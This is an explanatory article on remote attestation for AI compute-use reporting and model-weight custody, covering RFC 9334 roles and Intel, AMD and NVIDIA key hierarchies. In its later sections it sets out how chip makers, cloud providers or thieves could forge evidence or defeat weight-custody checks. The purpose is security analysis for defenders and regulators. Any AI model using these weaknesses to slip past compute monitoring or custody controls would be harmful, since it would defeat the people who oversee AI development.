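# Trust models for attesting AI compute use and model-weight custody

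## Who vouches for what in an attestation

In remote attestation, one computer sends another, over a network, signed evidence about its hardware and the software it is running. The technology is fairly ordinary, and websites that accept FIDO logins, for example, use it to learn whether they can rely on the device that checked the user's fingerprint. AI companies and researchers have found two newer uses for it. One is to certify how a developer used its AI chips, such as how much computation went into a training run. The other is to decide which machine may receive the key that unlocks a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

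A single hosted model involves all the parties that matter. A developer trains the model and rents machines from a cloud provider to run it. Those machines contain a chip maker's processors. A customer, say a hospital, sends patient records to the model and gets answers back. A regulator wants to know how the developer uses its computing power.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a tension between three parties. The developer wants to keep the weights from the cloud provider and the customer. The customer wants to keep its inputs and the model's outputs from the other two. The cloud provider wants to host the service and be able to assure both that it sees neither the weights nor the customer's data. Encryption alone can't meet these needs, because running a model takes weights and inputs in readable form, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged the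 methods for computing on encrypted data too immature for models of this size. So at some point the weights and the customer's inputs sit unencrypted in memory on somebody else's computer. Cohere's *Security Model*, written for a commercial service with similar parties, describes the infrastructure provider as able to read anything in host memory unless the hardware prevents it.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) supplied the vocabulary that much later work uses to describe who does what in an attestation. It is better known as RFC 9334, its number in the series of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. The IETF published it as "Informational" rather than as a standard, and it defines roles and messages but no protocol. Its five authors included people from Intel, a chip maker,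 and Microsoft, a cloud provider.

### The building blocks

A digest is a short, fixed-length number that a computer calculates from a file or message. According to definitions collected by the US standards agency NIST, changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different digest, so two parties can compare digests instead of whole files.

IEEE's *Digital signatures* explains that a signer creates a digital signature by calculating a digest of the message and applying a private key to it, and that anyone with the mathematically linked public key can check that the signature fits the message. A valid signature establishes who signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't hide the contents, and an attester can't make a false measurement true by signing it, as *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) points out.

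A public key doesn't show whose it is, so it needs a certificate, which is a signed statement of who owns the key. The signer's own key may also need a certificate, and this forms a certificate chain that ends at a trust anchor, a public key the checker has already accepted as authoritative. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a study of confidential computing in public clouds, traces one such chain for AMD's processors, in which AMD vouches for a root key, the root key certifies an intermediate key, and the intermediate key certifies a key specific to each chip. The checker has to verify every certificate in the chain and confirm that none has been revoked.

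A nonce is an unpredictable number that the checking party sends and the machine includes in what it signs. Without one, an attacker could record a healthy machine's evidence, corrupt the machine, and then send the old recording. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) describes this replay attack. However, Birkholz and colleagues note that a matching nonce shows only that the signature is recent. The signed values may be much older, for instance if the machine recorded them when it started up and has been running for weeks.

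A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's administrators. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Common Terminology for Confidential Computing* (2022) defines it as an environment where outsiders can't read or change the data inside or change the code. A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine that runs in a TEE.

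A measurement is a digest of software or configuration that the machine records before or while the software runs. Machines usually build up measurements in layers. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, which then measures the operating system's kernel. The bootloader must not be able to alter the measurement that the read-only code made of it, or a tampered bootloader could hide the tampering.

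Measurements have two limits. First, they cover only what a component in the chain measured. Eisoldt and colleagues report that on AMD's confidential virtual machines, the launch measurement typically covers the virtual firmware but not the operating system, unless the operator adds a mechanism that includes digests of the kernel. Second, a measurement identifies software but doesn't show whether that software is trustworthy. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* gives the example of a model-serving program that contains a function for exporting the weights. If the parties approve that program, a machine running it will pass attestation with the export function still in place.

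*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a basic check in which the checking party confirms that the signature leads back to the processor maker's certificates, that the measurement matches one it already trusts, and that the nonce is fresh. If all three hold, the checking party has evidence that the remote machine started up with the approved software in a real TEE.

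### The roles and their messages

RFC 9334 splits that check among several roles, and defines each role by the messages it produces and consumes.

| Role | Consumes | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | | Evidence about its own state |
| Endorser | | Endorsements, which vouch for the attester's signing key and other abilities |
| Reference value provider | | Reference values, the known-good measurements |
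| Verifier owner | | Appraisal policy for evidence |
| Verifier | Evidence, endorsements, reference values, appraisal policy for evidence | Attestation results |
| Relying party owner | | Appraisal policy for attestation results |
| Relying party | Attestation results, appraisal policy for attestation results | A decision, such as releasing a key |

Attestation involves two appraisals. The verifier applies one policy to the evidence and signs a result. The relying party then applies its own policy to that result and decides whether to act. The result may be a simple yes or no, or a detailed description of the machine, which leaves more for the relying party to decide. Until it has an authentic result that satisfies its policy, the relying party treats the attester as non-compliant.

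The division saves the relying party a lot of work. Evidence differs between chip makers, and checking it requires each maker's certificates and current reference values. A relying party that accepts a verifier's results needs to trust only one signer.

The two policy owners decide what counts as good, though they are easy to overlook because they sign nothing about any particular machine. A verifier owner might require an exact match with one reference value, or accept any measurement from a set or any version number within a range. Every signature in the exchange would still be valid if an attacker changed the policies, endorsements or reference values, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who can do this compromises the whole process.

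### Two routes for the evidence

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways of getting from evidence to decision, and name them after familiar paperwork.

In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier and gets back a signed attestation result. It can store the result and present it to several relying parties, as a traveller shows the same passport at several borders. The cloud machine could present one result first to the service that holds the developer's decryption key and later to the hospital.

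In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party. The relying party forwards it, without interpreting it, to a verifier, which returns the result. This is how a volunteer organisation has the police check an applicant. For example, the hospital would receive the cloud machine's evidence and forward it to a verifier it chose.

In the passport model, the machine may have changed since the verifier checked it, so each relying party must decide how old a result it will accept. If the parties can't rely on synchronised clocks, this model also needs a second nonce, from the relying party, in addition to the verifier's. The background-check model avoids stale results but needs a verifier to be available for every new request. It may also expose the evidence itself to the relying party. This is a serious drawback in some settings, since evidence can include firmware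 versions, and an attacker who learns that a machine runs a vulnerable version can target that vulnerability.

The passport model also depends more on agreed formats. A chip maker can use any format for evidence, because only the verifier has to parse it, but every relying party that receives an attestation result has to understand it. Standards for evidence are nevertheless further along than standards for results. *TrustMee* (2026) lists RFC 9711, a standard token that can carry evidence, and RFC 9999, a common wrapper for messages between roles. The two main formats for attestation results were still drafts in August 2026, according to *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026).

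### Two kinds of issuer

People who write about credentials talk of their "issuer", and in attestation the word can mean at least two parties with quite different powers.

A chip maker issues a certificate for a key to vouch that the private half sits inside one of its real processors. A verifier checks evidence from a machine and vouches that the machine satisfied specific rules at a specific time. The certificate can stay the same for years while the machine's software changes daily, so it doesn't show whether today's software is any good. It also doesn't show whether the machine is authorised. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer.

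Either issuer can cause a relying party to trust a false attestation. If a chip maker certifies a key whose private half an attacker holds, the attacker can forge evidence for a machine that doesn't exist, and verifiers that trust the maker's certificates will accept it. A verifier can reject some of these forgeries by accepting only devices whose keys it already has on file. A dishonest verifier can sign a favourable result for evidence that failed, or for no evidence at all, and a relying party on the passport route would have only that signature to rely on.

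Neighbouring fields add to the confusion by using these terms differently. In *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2024), from W3C, the web's main standards body, an issuer creates a credential, such as a university awarding a degree, and a "verifier" checks it, such as an employer. In those terms, the verifier in RFC 9334 is an issuer, and the employer is closer to a relying party. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "Verifier" more broadly, for whoever checks that a state or company is keeping to the rules. It is safest to name both the signer and the thing issued: a hardware certificate, an attestation result, a workload certificate that records what a chip computed, or a manifest that sets out who may unlock a set of weights.

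### Roles, companies and trust

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* says the separation that matters in RFC 9334 is between the verifier, which judges the measurements, and the relying party, which acts on the verdict. These roles are architecturally distinct, but the same company can hold both. In the RFC, Birkholz and colleagues allow one entity to take on any combination of roles, and mention a verifier and relying party on the same machine as one variation. An endorser may also be the reference value provider, and they give a manufacturer as the typical holder of both roles. They ask implementers to evaluate whether the assumed security properties still hold without the separation, but leave how to do this out of scope.

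RFC 9334 distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. Trust is a choice that one party makes about another system, and trustworthiness is a quality of that system that the party can consider when choosing. A relying party that stores a verifier's public key as a trust anchor is choosing to trust that verifier, whether or not the verifier is trustworthy. Attestation then gives the relying party information about the attester's trustworthiness, but not about the verifier's unless the relying party requires the verifier to go through attestation too, which RFC 9334 permits.

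Confidential computing is often sold as removing the developer's need to trust the cloud provider, but it moves much of that trust to other parties. Whether that is an improvement depends on who those parties are. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for running a model on infrastructure the model's provider doesn't control, evidence checking and key release replace direct trust in the platform. But NVIDIA lists a compromised attestation or key-release administrator among the things the design does not protect against, and the platform's operator can still switch the machine off.

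RFC 9334 contains a use case close to the developer's situation. A device manufacturer puts a machine-learning model into the devices it sells and wants to stop anyone from copying it, possibly including the people who bought the devices. A protected environment in the device goes through attestation with a service the manufacturer runs. If it passes, the service releases the model or the key to an encrypted copy already on the device. The device is the attester and the manufacturer's service is the relying party.

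For the hosted model, the attester is the confidential virtual machine on the cloud provider's hardware, together with the AI chip that does the heavy computation. The chip maker is the endorser and provides the reference values for its own firmware. The developer provides the reference values for the serving software, which loads the weights and runs the model. The relying party is the key broker, the service that releases the decryption key. Its owner, in the RFC's sense, is whoever writes the release policy, either the developer or a custodian to whom the developer has given that control.

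The remaining role is the verifier, which is not identified in the use case. The manufacturer's service seems to do its own checking. In the hosted case, the developer, the chip maker, the cloud provider or an outside firm could run the verifier. NVIDIA's design has a "key-release authority" that holds the reference values, the verifier's policy and the key-release policy, combining several of the RFC's roles.

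The hospital is also a relying party. Before it sends any records, it wants to know that the program receiving them is the inference service it expects and won't keep copies. The regulator is a third relying party. One machine can serve all three, since RFC 9334 lets a device produce evidence for different relying parties by different routes.

### How compute was used, and who can unlock the weights

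What the regulator wants to know and what the developer wants to know are different enough to need different evidence.

The regulator mostly wants to know how compute has been used. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sketches how a chip could report this. Meters on the chip count clock cycles or some other sign of computational activity. The chip generates a key pair, the owner shares the public key before measurement starts, and the chip signs the readings with the private key so that a regulator can tell they came from that device. The workload certificates of Baker and colleagues give more detail about the job. The developer declares whether it is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will sit, and trusted system software on the machines checks the declaration. In RFC 9334's terms, the certificate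 is evidence if the software only signs a log for someone else to examine later. If the software runs the checks and signs the outcome, the certificate is closer to an attestation result, and the software acts as a verifier.

The developer is concerned with custody of the weights, which requires deciding whether to release the key to a particular machine at that moment. In the procedure the Agentic AI Foundation describes, the key broker sends a single-use challenge, and the serving machine returns evidence tied to it. The broker then compares the measurement with the approved list and either releases the key or refuses.

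Custody and compute-use attestations also guard against different parties. A developer relies on custody evidence to guard against the cloud provider. For compute use, the suspected party is the developer, who may have the cloud provider's help in hiding what it does.

Withholding evidence also has opposite effects for custody and compute use. A machine that sends the key broker nothing gets no key, but a developer that sends the regulator nothing about a training run may have hidden that run, even if its certificates for other runs are genuine. Baker and colleagues therefore treat completeness as a separate check. For instance, chips could keep a secure count of the certificates they have generated, or the regulator could compare the chip-hours on the certificates with the hours that the developer's known chips must have been running. A later check like this can't undo a custody failure,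 because once the wrong machine has the key and a copy of the encrypted weights, finding the error doesn't get them back.

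## Who can sign for a chip

The key broker and the hospital both rely on the chip maker's claim that a signing key sits inside one genuine chip and that nothing outside that chip can use it. But the maker puts the secrets into its chips, so it may be able to sign for them.

A chip's maker could produce false evidence in three ways. It could keep a copy of the secret from which the chip computes its signing key, certify a key that has never been in a chip, or sign firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip's security functions) that makes a real chip report something false.

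A chip typically stores a secret in fuses, tiny components that the factory sets permanently, and computes a signing key from it when needed. The same secret and inputs always give the same key, so anyone who has copies of them can compute the key on an ordinary server and sign as the chip.

### Intel's root keys

Intel has two kinds of TEE. SGX protects part of a program, in an area called an enclave, and TDX protects a whole virtual machine. Intel certifies both through one service. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, the documentation for a confidential-computing product, traces the SGX keys from Intel's root to the customer's application.

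| Private key | Who has it | What it signs |
|---|---|---|
| Root authority key | Intel | Certificates for Intel's intermediate authorities |
| Processor authority key | Intel | A certificate for each processor's certification key |
| Certification key | The processor, which derives it from a root provisioning key that Intel also holds | A report that vouches for the attestation key |
| Attestation key | The quoting enclave, a small Intel program on the machine | The report on the customer's application |

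The chip's secret enters the chain through the certification key. Each processor has its own root provisioning key, and Intel keeps a copy of every one. The processor never releases this key. When an enclave requests a derived key, the processor computes it using the identity of whoever signed that enclave. Intel's certification enclave therefore gets the right key, while one written by the cloud provider gets a different, useless key.

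Intel has a practical reason to keep the copies. According to Morphisms' *Key Derivation*, a processor's certificate request includes a key derived from its secret, and Intel derives the same key from its own records to check that the request came from a real Intel processor. Intel needs some record to tell a processor from a program imitating one, but a record of public keys could serve the same purpose without letting Intel sign for the processor.

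With the copies, Intel could in principle sign evidence for a machine that doesn't exist. It would derive a real processor's certification key on an ordinary server, generate a new attestation key, and sign a report stating that the attestation key belongs to a genuine quoting enclave. It would then sign a second report containing the broker's nonce and whatever measurement the key broker requires, and every signature would be valid. Intel doesn't describe this procedure, but it follows from the key hierarchy. Sharemind accordingly lists secure storage and proper use of the root provisioning keys among the things a user has to trust Intel for.

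Intel could also use the processor authority key to certify a new key pair, even if it had kept no copies of processors' keys. A verifier that accepts only processors it has on file would reject a certificate for any other processor. If Intel instead issued a second certificate for a processor on file, with the same firmware versions but a different key, anyone who compared the two certificates would see the conflict. Neither check would detect a forgery made with a copied key, because the forgery uses the real processor's certificate.

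Intel treats another secret, the root sealing key, differently. Intel says that it generates this key at random during manufacturing, burns it into the processor's fuses and then removes all traces from its own systems. The sealing key protects data that enclaves save for later. Deleting Intel's copy keeps that data from Intel, but it doesn't affect the certification key, so it doesn't prevent Intel from impersonating its processors. Intel made the statement in answer to a question about how outsiders could validate the key's privacy, but its answer only describes its process and doesn't offer a way to check it.

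Intel's *Attestation Services* describes a registration service to which servers with several processors send the root keys that their processors share. Intel (2020) specifies a "Cached Keys" flag in these servers' certificates, which indicates whether the service has kept those keys. The flag is useful, but the relying party has only Intel's signature as evidence that it is accurate.

### EPID and DCAP

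If a certificate is tied to one processor, anyone who sees the processor's evidence can recognise that machine. Intel's first attestation scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), avoided this with group signatures. Each processor in a group had its own private key, but a single public key could check signatures from all of them, so a verifier could tell that a member of the group had signed but not which one. To join, a processor ran a protocol with Intel that gave it a private key Intel didn't know.

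On this point, EPID looks better than a scheme in which Intel can recompute a processor's certification key. But Intel decided who could join an EPID group. According to Intel's EPID documentation, the issuer is responsible for group membership, and the only available issuer is Intel's own key generation facility.

The mathematics of a group signature doesn't prevent the issuer from admitting a fake member. The issuer could have run both sides of the joining protocol and obtained a valid private key for a processor that didn't exist. Keeping members' keys secret from the issuer doesn't rule this out, because the issuer wouldn't have needed any of them. Anonymity would also have made the fake member harder to find, since outsiders couldn't link its signatures to a particular machine or count the members. There is no sign that Intel created such a member.

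Intel also did the checking under EPID. According to Sharemind, the customer had to send each piece of evidence to Intel's attestation service, which returned a signed verdict, and needed a commercial licence to check production enclaves. Intel could have signed a false verdict without inventing a group member.

The newer scheme is Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP). Intel says it introduced DCAP after large enterprises and service providers asked to build their own attestation capabilities. A customer can download and store Intel's certificates, then check evidence without contacting Intel each time. Newer processors no longer support EPID, so DCAP is the relevant scheme for current machines.

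DCAP reduced Intel's control over checking attestations, but Intel can still sign for a processor. Intel doesn't know the attestation key that the quoting enclave generates, but a forger with the certification key could create another attestation key and vouch for it. DCAP certificates identify the processor or server, so a suspicious verifier can spot an invented one more easily than an extra member of an anonymous EPID group.

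### AMD's chip and cloud keys

SEV-SNP is AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines. A small separate processor on the chip, the AMD Secure Processor, produces the evidence and signs it with one of two kinds of key. The Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) belongs to one chip, and the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) belongs to a cloud provider.

The VCEK changes with the chip's firmware. Older AMD processors signed with one fixed key, so an attacker could install an old version with a known flaw, steal the key, and sign reports that claimed to come from the latest version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how AMD tried to prevent this. The chip starts with a root seed in its fuses and hashes it repeatedly:

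s(255) = root seed, and s(i − 1) = Hash(s(i)).

Firmware version v gets a value computed from s(v). The chip hashes the seed 244 times to get s(11) and 245 times to get s(10). Version 11 can therefore compute version 10's value with one more hash, but version 10 can't compute version 11's, because nobody can run a good hash function backwards. The chip hashes the result once more and passes it up to the next layer of firmware, where the process repeats with that layer's version number.

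All of this depends on the root seed staying secret. AMD doesn't publish how it protects the seed inside the chip, so Shen and Qin had to reverse-engineer the protections when they extracted the seed from one generation of processors.

AMD doesn't say whether it keeps a copy either, but its certificate service strongly suggests that it does. In AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), a customer sends the service a chip's identifier and a set of firmware version numbers, and the service generates the certificate on request instead of retrieving a stored one. Customers can also fetch certificates for firmware that AMD hasn't released yet. Each certificate contains the public key the chip will have once it runs that firmware, so AMD must be able to work out the key before the chip has used it.

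It seems much more likely that AMD holds a secret for each chip and computes the keys from it on request than that it recorded every possible public key at the factory. On the Milan generation, the service accepts 128 values for each of three version numbers and 256 for a fourth, which makes more than 500 million combinations per chip. If AMD does hold these secrets, it could also compute the private keys and sign as the chip. As a safeguard, AMD says it runs the service on hardware security modules, which are built to use keys without letting their operators read them.

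The VLEK requires less guesswork. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) defines its seed as a 256-bit value unique to each combination of cloud provider and processor product. Enclaive's *AMD SEV PKI* says AMD's key service maintains that seed. The cloud provider requests key material from the service and loads it into its chips. Shen and Qin describe the VCEK as the secure channel for this delivery, so the provider should not be able to read the key it delivers.

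All of a provider's chips of the same product, running the same firmware versions, share one VLEK. Its certificate identifies the provider instead of the chip, so a developer can tell from the certificate that the evidence came from one of that provider's chips, but not which one, or whether two reports came from different machines. A stolen VLEK would also do more damage than a stolen VCEK, because the thief could sign for every chip that shares the key instead of just one.

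The virtual machine can select which of the two keys signs its report, according to a Linux patch that Lendacky (2024) replied to. A developer that approves machines individually would want the VCEK, and so would a regulator that needs to count the chips used in a training run.

### NVIDIA's device identity keys

NVIDIA publishes less about the security of its AI chips. For *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) had to piece together the H100 chip's design from patents, talks, forum posts and intercepted traffic between the chip and its driver. They describe a unique identity key in each chip's fuses. At startup, the chip uses measurements of its own state to derive a separate attestation key, which it certifies with the identity key. An NVIDIA authority certifies the identity key, and two further certificates lead up to NVIDIA's root.

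Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, largely from NVIDIA's patents, that the factory burns in the identity key and that only one security processor on the chip can read it. They don't establish whether the chip or factory equipment generated the key. If the chip did, NVIDIA need never have seen the private half. If factory equipment generated the key and wrote it into the fuses, a copy existed outside the chip, at least briefly, and they don't establish whether any copy remains.

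NVIDIA's clearest assurance is about its GB200 switch system. It says that the private keys used to sign evidence in that system are held only by the parts that sign with them, and that its own role is to supply the certificates. The statement doesn't cover NVIDIA's AI chips, though the company may well treat them the same way.

In the version of its licence terms last modified in September 2026, NVIDIA says it may collect information about a customer's GPU "including device unique identity key pair". A key pair includes the private key, so read literally, the clause lets NVIDIA collect a key that is supposed never to leave the chip. NVIDIA may have meant only the public key and its certificate. The clause is weak evidence that NVIDIA holds private keys, though a clear statement about GPUs would be better.

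NVIDIA can certify new keys whatever happens to the original ones. For its switch trays, NVIDIA says that each manufacturing facility has certificate authorities that certify device identities directly, so anyone who controlled a facility's authority could create a false device. Some components support only NVIDIA's own attestation certificates, but NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that its BlueField-3 network device also accepts a customer's certificates. A data centre owner could use a similar arrangement to certify each device on delivery. A verifier that required the owner's certificate would then reject any device NVIDIA had invented, but it would still accept signatures made with a copy of a key that the owner had certified.

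### A cloud provider that makes its own hardware

Amazon designs the Nitro hardware used in its data centres. It also runs the certificate authority behind attestation for Nitro Enclaves, the isolated virtual machines it offers to cloud customers.

When a developer rents an Intel or AMD machine from a separate cloud provider, the provider runs the machine, but only the chip maker can sign the chip's certificates. Stealing the weights with forged evidence would therefore normally require the two to cooperate, or one to compromise the other. On Nitro, Amazon both runs the machines and controls the signing keys. Nitro's evidence can still protect the developer from outside attackers, and from an Amazon employee who can reach the machines but not the keys, but it can't give the developer independent grounds for trusting Amazon itself.

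### Firmware signing

A chip maker could change what its chips report even if it had destroyed every copy of their secrets and never certified a false key. On AMD's processors, firmware assembles the attestation report. If AMD signed a firmware version that replaced a virtual machine's real measurement with one AMD chose, the chip would accept the update and sign the false report with its real key.

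AMD's versioned keys offer little protection against this. They prevent anyone from passing off old firmware as new, but the key depends on the firmware's version number, not on a digest of its code. AMD could give altered firmware the same version number as the unaltered release, and the chip would derive the same VCEK for both. A verifier that required the latest version would accept either.

Intel has a similar power through the enclaves it signs. Sharemind notes that users trust Intel to release only enclaves that don't misuse the certification key. Users can partly check the quoting enclave by comparing the code digest in its report with Intel's reference values, or by auditing its source code. But the certification enclave certifies that digest, so a malicious certification enclave could supply the expected value for a malicious quoting enclave.

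NVIDIA's chips check for NVIDIA's signature before they run firmware, and Gu and colleagues found that most of the components involved are closed to inspection. Altered firmware should produce a measurement that doesn't match the reference values, but NVIDIA also publishes those values. It could openly publish new values that match the altered firmware, or it could alter a component that takes the measurements.

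Chip makers can't easily give up the power to update firmware, because they need it to fix security flaws. A chip that rejected all new firmware would be safe from malicious updates but would keep every vulnerability in its original firmware.

There appears to be no public case of Intel, AMD or NVIDIA forging evidence by any of these methods, and a company caught doing so would damage a product that depends on customers' trust. But the lack of known cases is only modest reassurance about copied keys, because a good forgery would look the same as real evidence. Formal proofs don't rule out forgery either. *Understanding Attestation*, a mathematical analysis of SGX, takes as axioms how the hardware behaves and how processors get their signing keys, so its conclusions hold only if the maker does what it promises.

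The methods also differ in how much help the maker would need. With a copied key, the maker could sign for a particular cloud machine from anywhere. Altered firmware has to run on a real chip. The maker could use its own chip, but if the certificate identified that chip, a verifier with a list of approved chips would reject the evidence. To get false evidence from the developer's machine, the maker would need someone to install the firmware there. The cloud provider is well placed to do this, and Shen and Qin note that AMD's design allows some firmware updates while the machine is running. Someone who stole the maker's firmware signing key could also produce false evidence from any machine whose firmware they could change.

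## Who checks the evidence

A chip maker's certificate helps the key broker only if a verifier checks the evidence that the chip signs. On a server that runs a large model, the verifier usually has two chips to check: the processor that runs the confidential virtual machine and the graphics processing unit (GPU), the AI chip that does most of the computation.

### One check, step by step

For a server with an Intel processor that supports TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, Gu and colleagues traced the GPU's part of the check. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) describes the processor's part. It is an IETF draft by engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA for machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

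The verifier starts the check by sending a new nonce for both chips to include in what they sign. This lets the verifier reject replays of old evidence.

As evidence, the processor reports digests of the virtual machine's initial contents and of software it loaded later, and version numbers for Intel's security components. It also reports whether the virtual machine is in debug mode, which lets the cloud provider's software read the machine's memory. The GPU reports 64 records, each with a digest of one component, such as a piece of firmware, along with its driver and firmware versions. The verifier checks the signatures on both reports, which exposes any change made after the chips signed them.

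Next, the verifier follows the certificate chain to catch a program that imitates a GPU. The GPU supplies two of the five certificates in NVIDIA's chain, and the driver (the software that operates the GPU) supplies the other three, including the root. The verifier replaces that root with its own copy, because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a complete chain that ended in an attacker's root.

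An attacker may have stolen the key behind a genuine certificate, so the verifier checks each certificate with NVIDIA's revocation service. This check catches only thefts that NVIDIA knows about. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists everything in NVIDIA's signed results, the verifier also checks a nonce in the service's response. Otherwise an attacker could replay a "good" response from before NVIDIA revoked the certificate.

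The verifier then compares the measurements with reference values. It downloads NVIDIA's values in two files, one for the driver version and one for the firmware stored on the GPU's board. It checks the signature on each file so that an attacker can't substitute one that lists tampered firmware as normal. A measurement that doesn't match reveals firmware or settings that NVIDIA didn't approve. The verifier also compares the serving software's measurements with the developer's reference values.

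A policy determines how to handle findings that are neither clean nor clearly bad. The May 2026 revision of the draft by Kostal and colleagues includes a sample result with the overall status "affirming", the format's term for a pass. But the details list the processor's security components as out of date and cite two Intel security advisories. They also show that the verifier found no reference values for some components, including the GPU's fuses and some of its firmware. The sample is only an illustration, but a key broker that checked only the overall status would release the key to such a machine. A policy can catch a weak machine that reports its weaknesses accurately, as long as someone has written a rule against them.

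The verifier signs its result and gives it an expiry time. The signature lets the key broker detect whether someone changed a fail to a pass in transit, and the expiry time lets it reject an old pass. Neither protects the broker from a verifier that signs a false result.

### Three places to run the check

The relying party can check the evidence itself. NVIDIA publishes a tool, the local verifier, that collects the GPU's evidence and compares it with the reference values. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that the tool still uses NVIDIA's cloud services for reference values and revocation. In the set-up that Gu and colleagues describe, the verifier runs inside the confidential virtual machine, on the server it is checking. A hospital that wants its own check would have to either receive the evidence and run the comparison on its own computer, or use the processor's evidence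 to confirm that the virtual machine ran an honest copy of the tool. NVIDIA discourages customers from running the tool by itself in production and recommends using it through a larger software kit.

NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, an option for customers whose machines have no internet connection. It stores copies of the reference values and revocation data on the customer's premises. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it, and the data still comes from NVIDIA. The stored revocation data can also be out of date, so a customer might accept a certificate for some time after NVIDIA has revoked it.

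In the second arrangement, the chip maker checks the evidence. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) receives the evidence, fetches the reference values and returns a signed result, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*. NVIDIA says that NRAS runs in a secure enclave that has itself been attested. The enclave could protect the check from intruders, but a customer who wanted to rely on that protection would need the enclave's evidence and a verifier other than NRAS to check it.

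The third arrangement uses another company's service, such as Intel Trust Authority. According to Intel (2026), the service checks the TDX evidence itself but forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS. It confirms that the response came from NRAS, copies it into a larger result and signs that result. If NRAS is unavailable, Intel's service returns an error instead of a result. Intel can instead run a local GPU verifier, but that verifier still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

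| Arrangement | Who compares the GPU evidence | Who supplies GPU certificates, revocation status and reference values | Who signs the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying party runs the local verifier | Relying party | NVIDIA | No outside signature needed |
| NRAS | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Intel Trust Authority, using NRAS | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA, then Intel |
| Intel Trust Authority, using a local GPU verifier | Intel | NVIDIA | Intel |

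Cloud providers also run verifiers, such as Microsoft's Azure Attestation, but a developer who wants protection from a cloud provider gains little if that provider checks its own machines.

### Is the chip maker's service the "most secure"?

NVIDIA titles its guide to the remote service *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. Whether the service is the most secure option depends on whom the relying party is worried about.

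NVIDIA has a reasonable case for checking evidence remotely if the threat is the cloud provider or an intruder in the virtual machine. A local verifier on a compromised machine could report a pass regardless of the evidence. NRAS signs its result elsewhere, so the compromised machine can't change it. Customers also don't have to maintain the checking software, which removes some opportunities for mistakes.

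The label is wrong if the threat is NVIDIA or someone who has broken into its systems. NVIDIA certifies the GPU's key, decides which certificates to revoke, publishes the reference values and signs the verdict. A relying party that receives only the verdict has nothing to compare it with. Running the comparison locally removes only NVIDIA's power over the verdict itself, because a local verifier would also accept a false certificate or a bad reference value. But the relying party would have the evidence and NVIDIA's signed reference file, which it could keep and show to someone else.

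A second verifier has the same limitation. Requiring several verifiers to agree can protect against a faulty or corrupt verifier, but not against errors in the data they share. If a bug in NRAS made it pass a GPU with the wrong firmware, Intel's service might well catch the error because it would do the comparison separately, using its local GPU verifier. But if NVIDIA published a reference file that listed malicious firmware as good, both services would download that file, find a match and sign a pass. Both would also accept a false certificate, or a stolen key that NVIDIA had failed to revoke.

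By default, Intel Trust Authority checks Intel's processor and NVIDIA's NRAS checks NVIDIA's GPU, so no second company checks either chip. For the processor, Intel Trust Authority has much the same concentration of roles as NRAS. Intel calls the services "two independent verifiers". Separate companies run them and neither can sign the other's result, but each service belongs to the maker of the chip it checks.

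A more independent verifier would need some inputs of its own, such as a list of the GPUs that the data centre received or reference values computed from source code. Computing reference values is feasible for the developer's serving software, but much harder for NVIDIA's firmware, most of which outsiders can't inspect. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user asked how to reproduce the driver measurements without querying a GPU. The reply explained what the measurements cover but gave no method.

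### Binding the processor and GPU together

That user had asked because the GPU still passed its check after they modified and loaded the NVIDIA driver module in the operating system's kernel. According to the reply, the "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check the kernel driver directly.

A relying party that checks only the GPU's evidence leaves a serious gap. The driver negotiates the keys that encrypt traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU, so a malicious driver could leak those keys and expose the weights in transit, even if the GPU is genuine. The processor's evidence therefore has to cover the driver, for instance through a measurement of the whole virtual machine image. Intel also warns that checking the GPU alone is not a complete solution, because the virtual machine controls what reaches the GPU.

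Checking the processor and the GPU separately isn't enough either, because a dishonest cloud provider could send processor evidence from one server and GPU evidence from another. Both would be genuine and pass the checks, but the virtual machine that received the weights might be using a GPU with its protections switched off.

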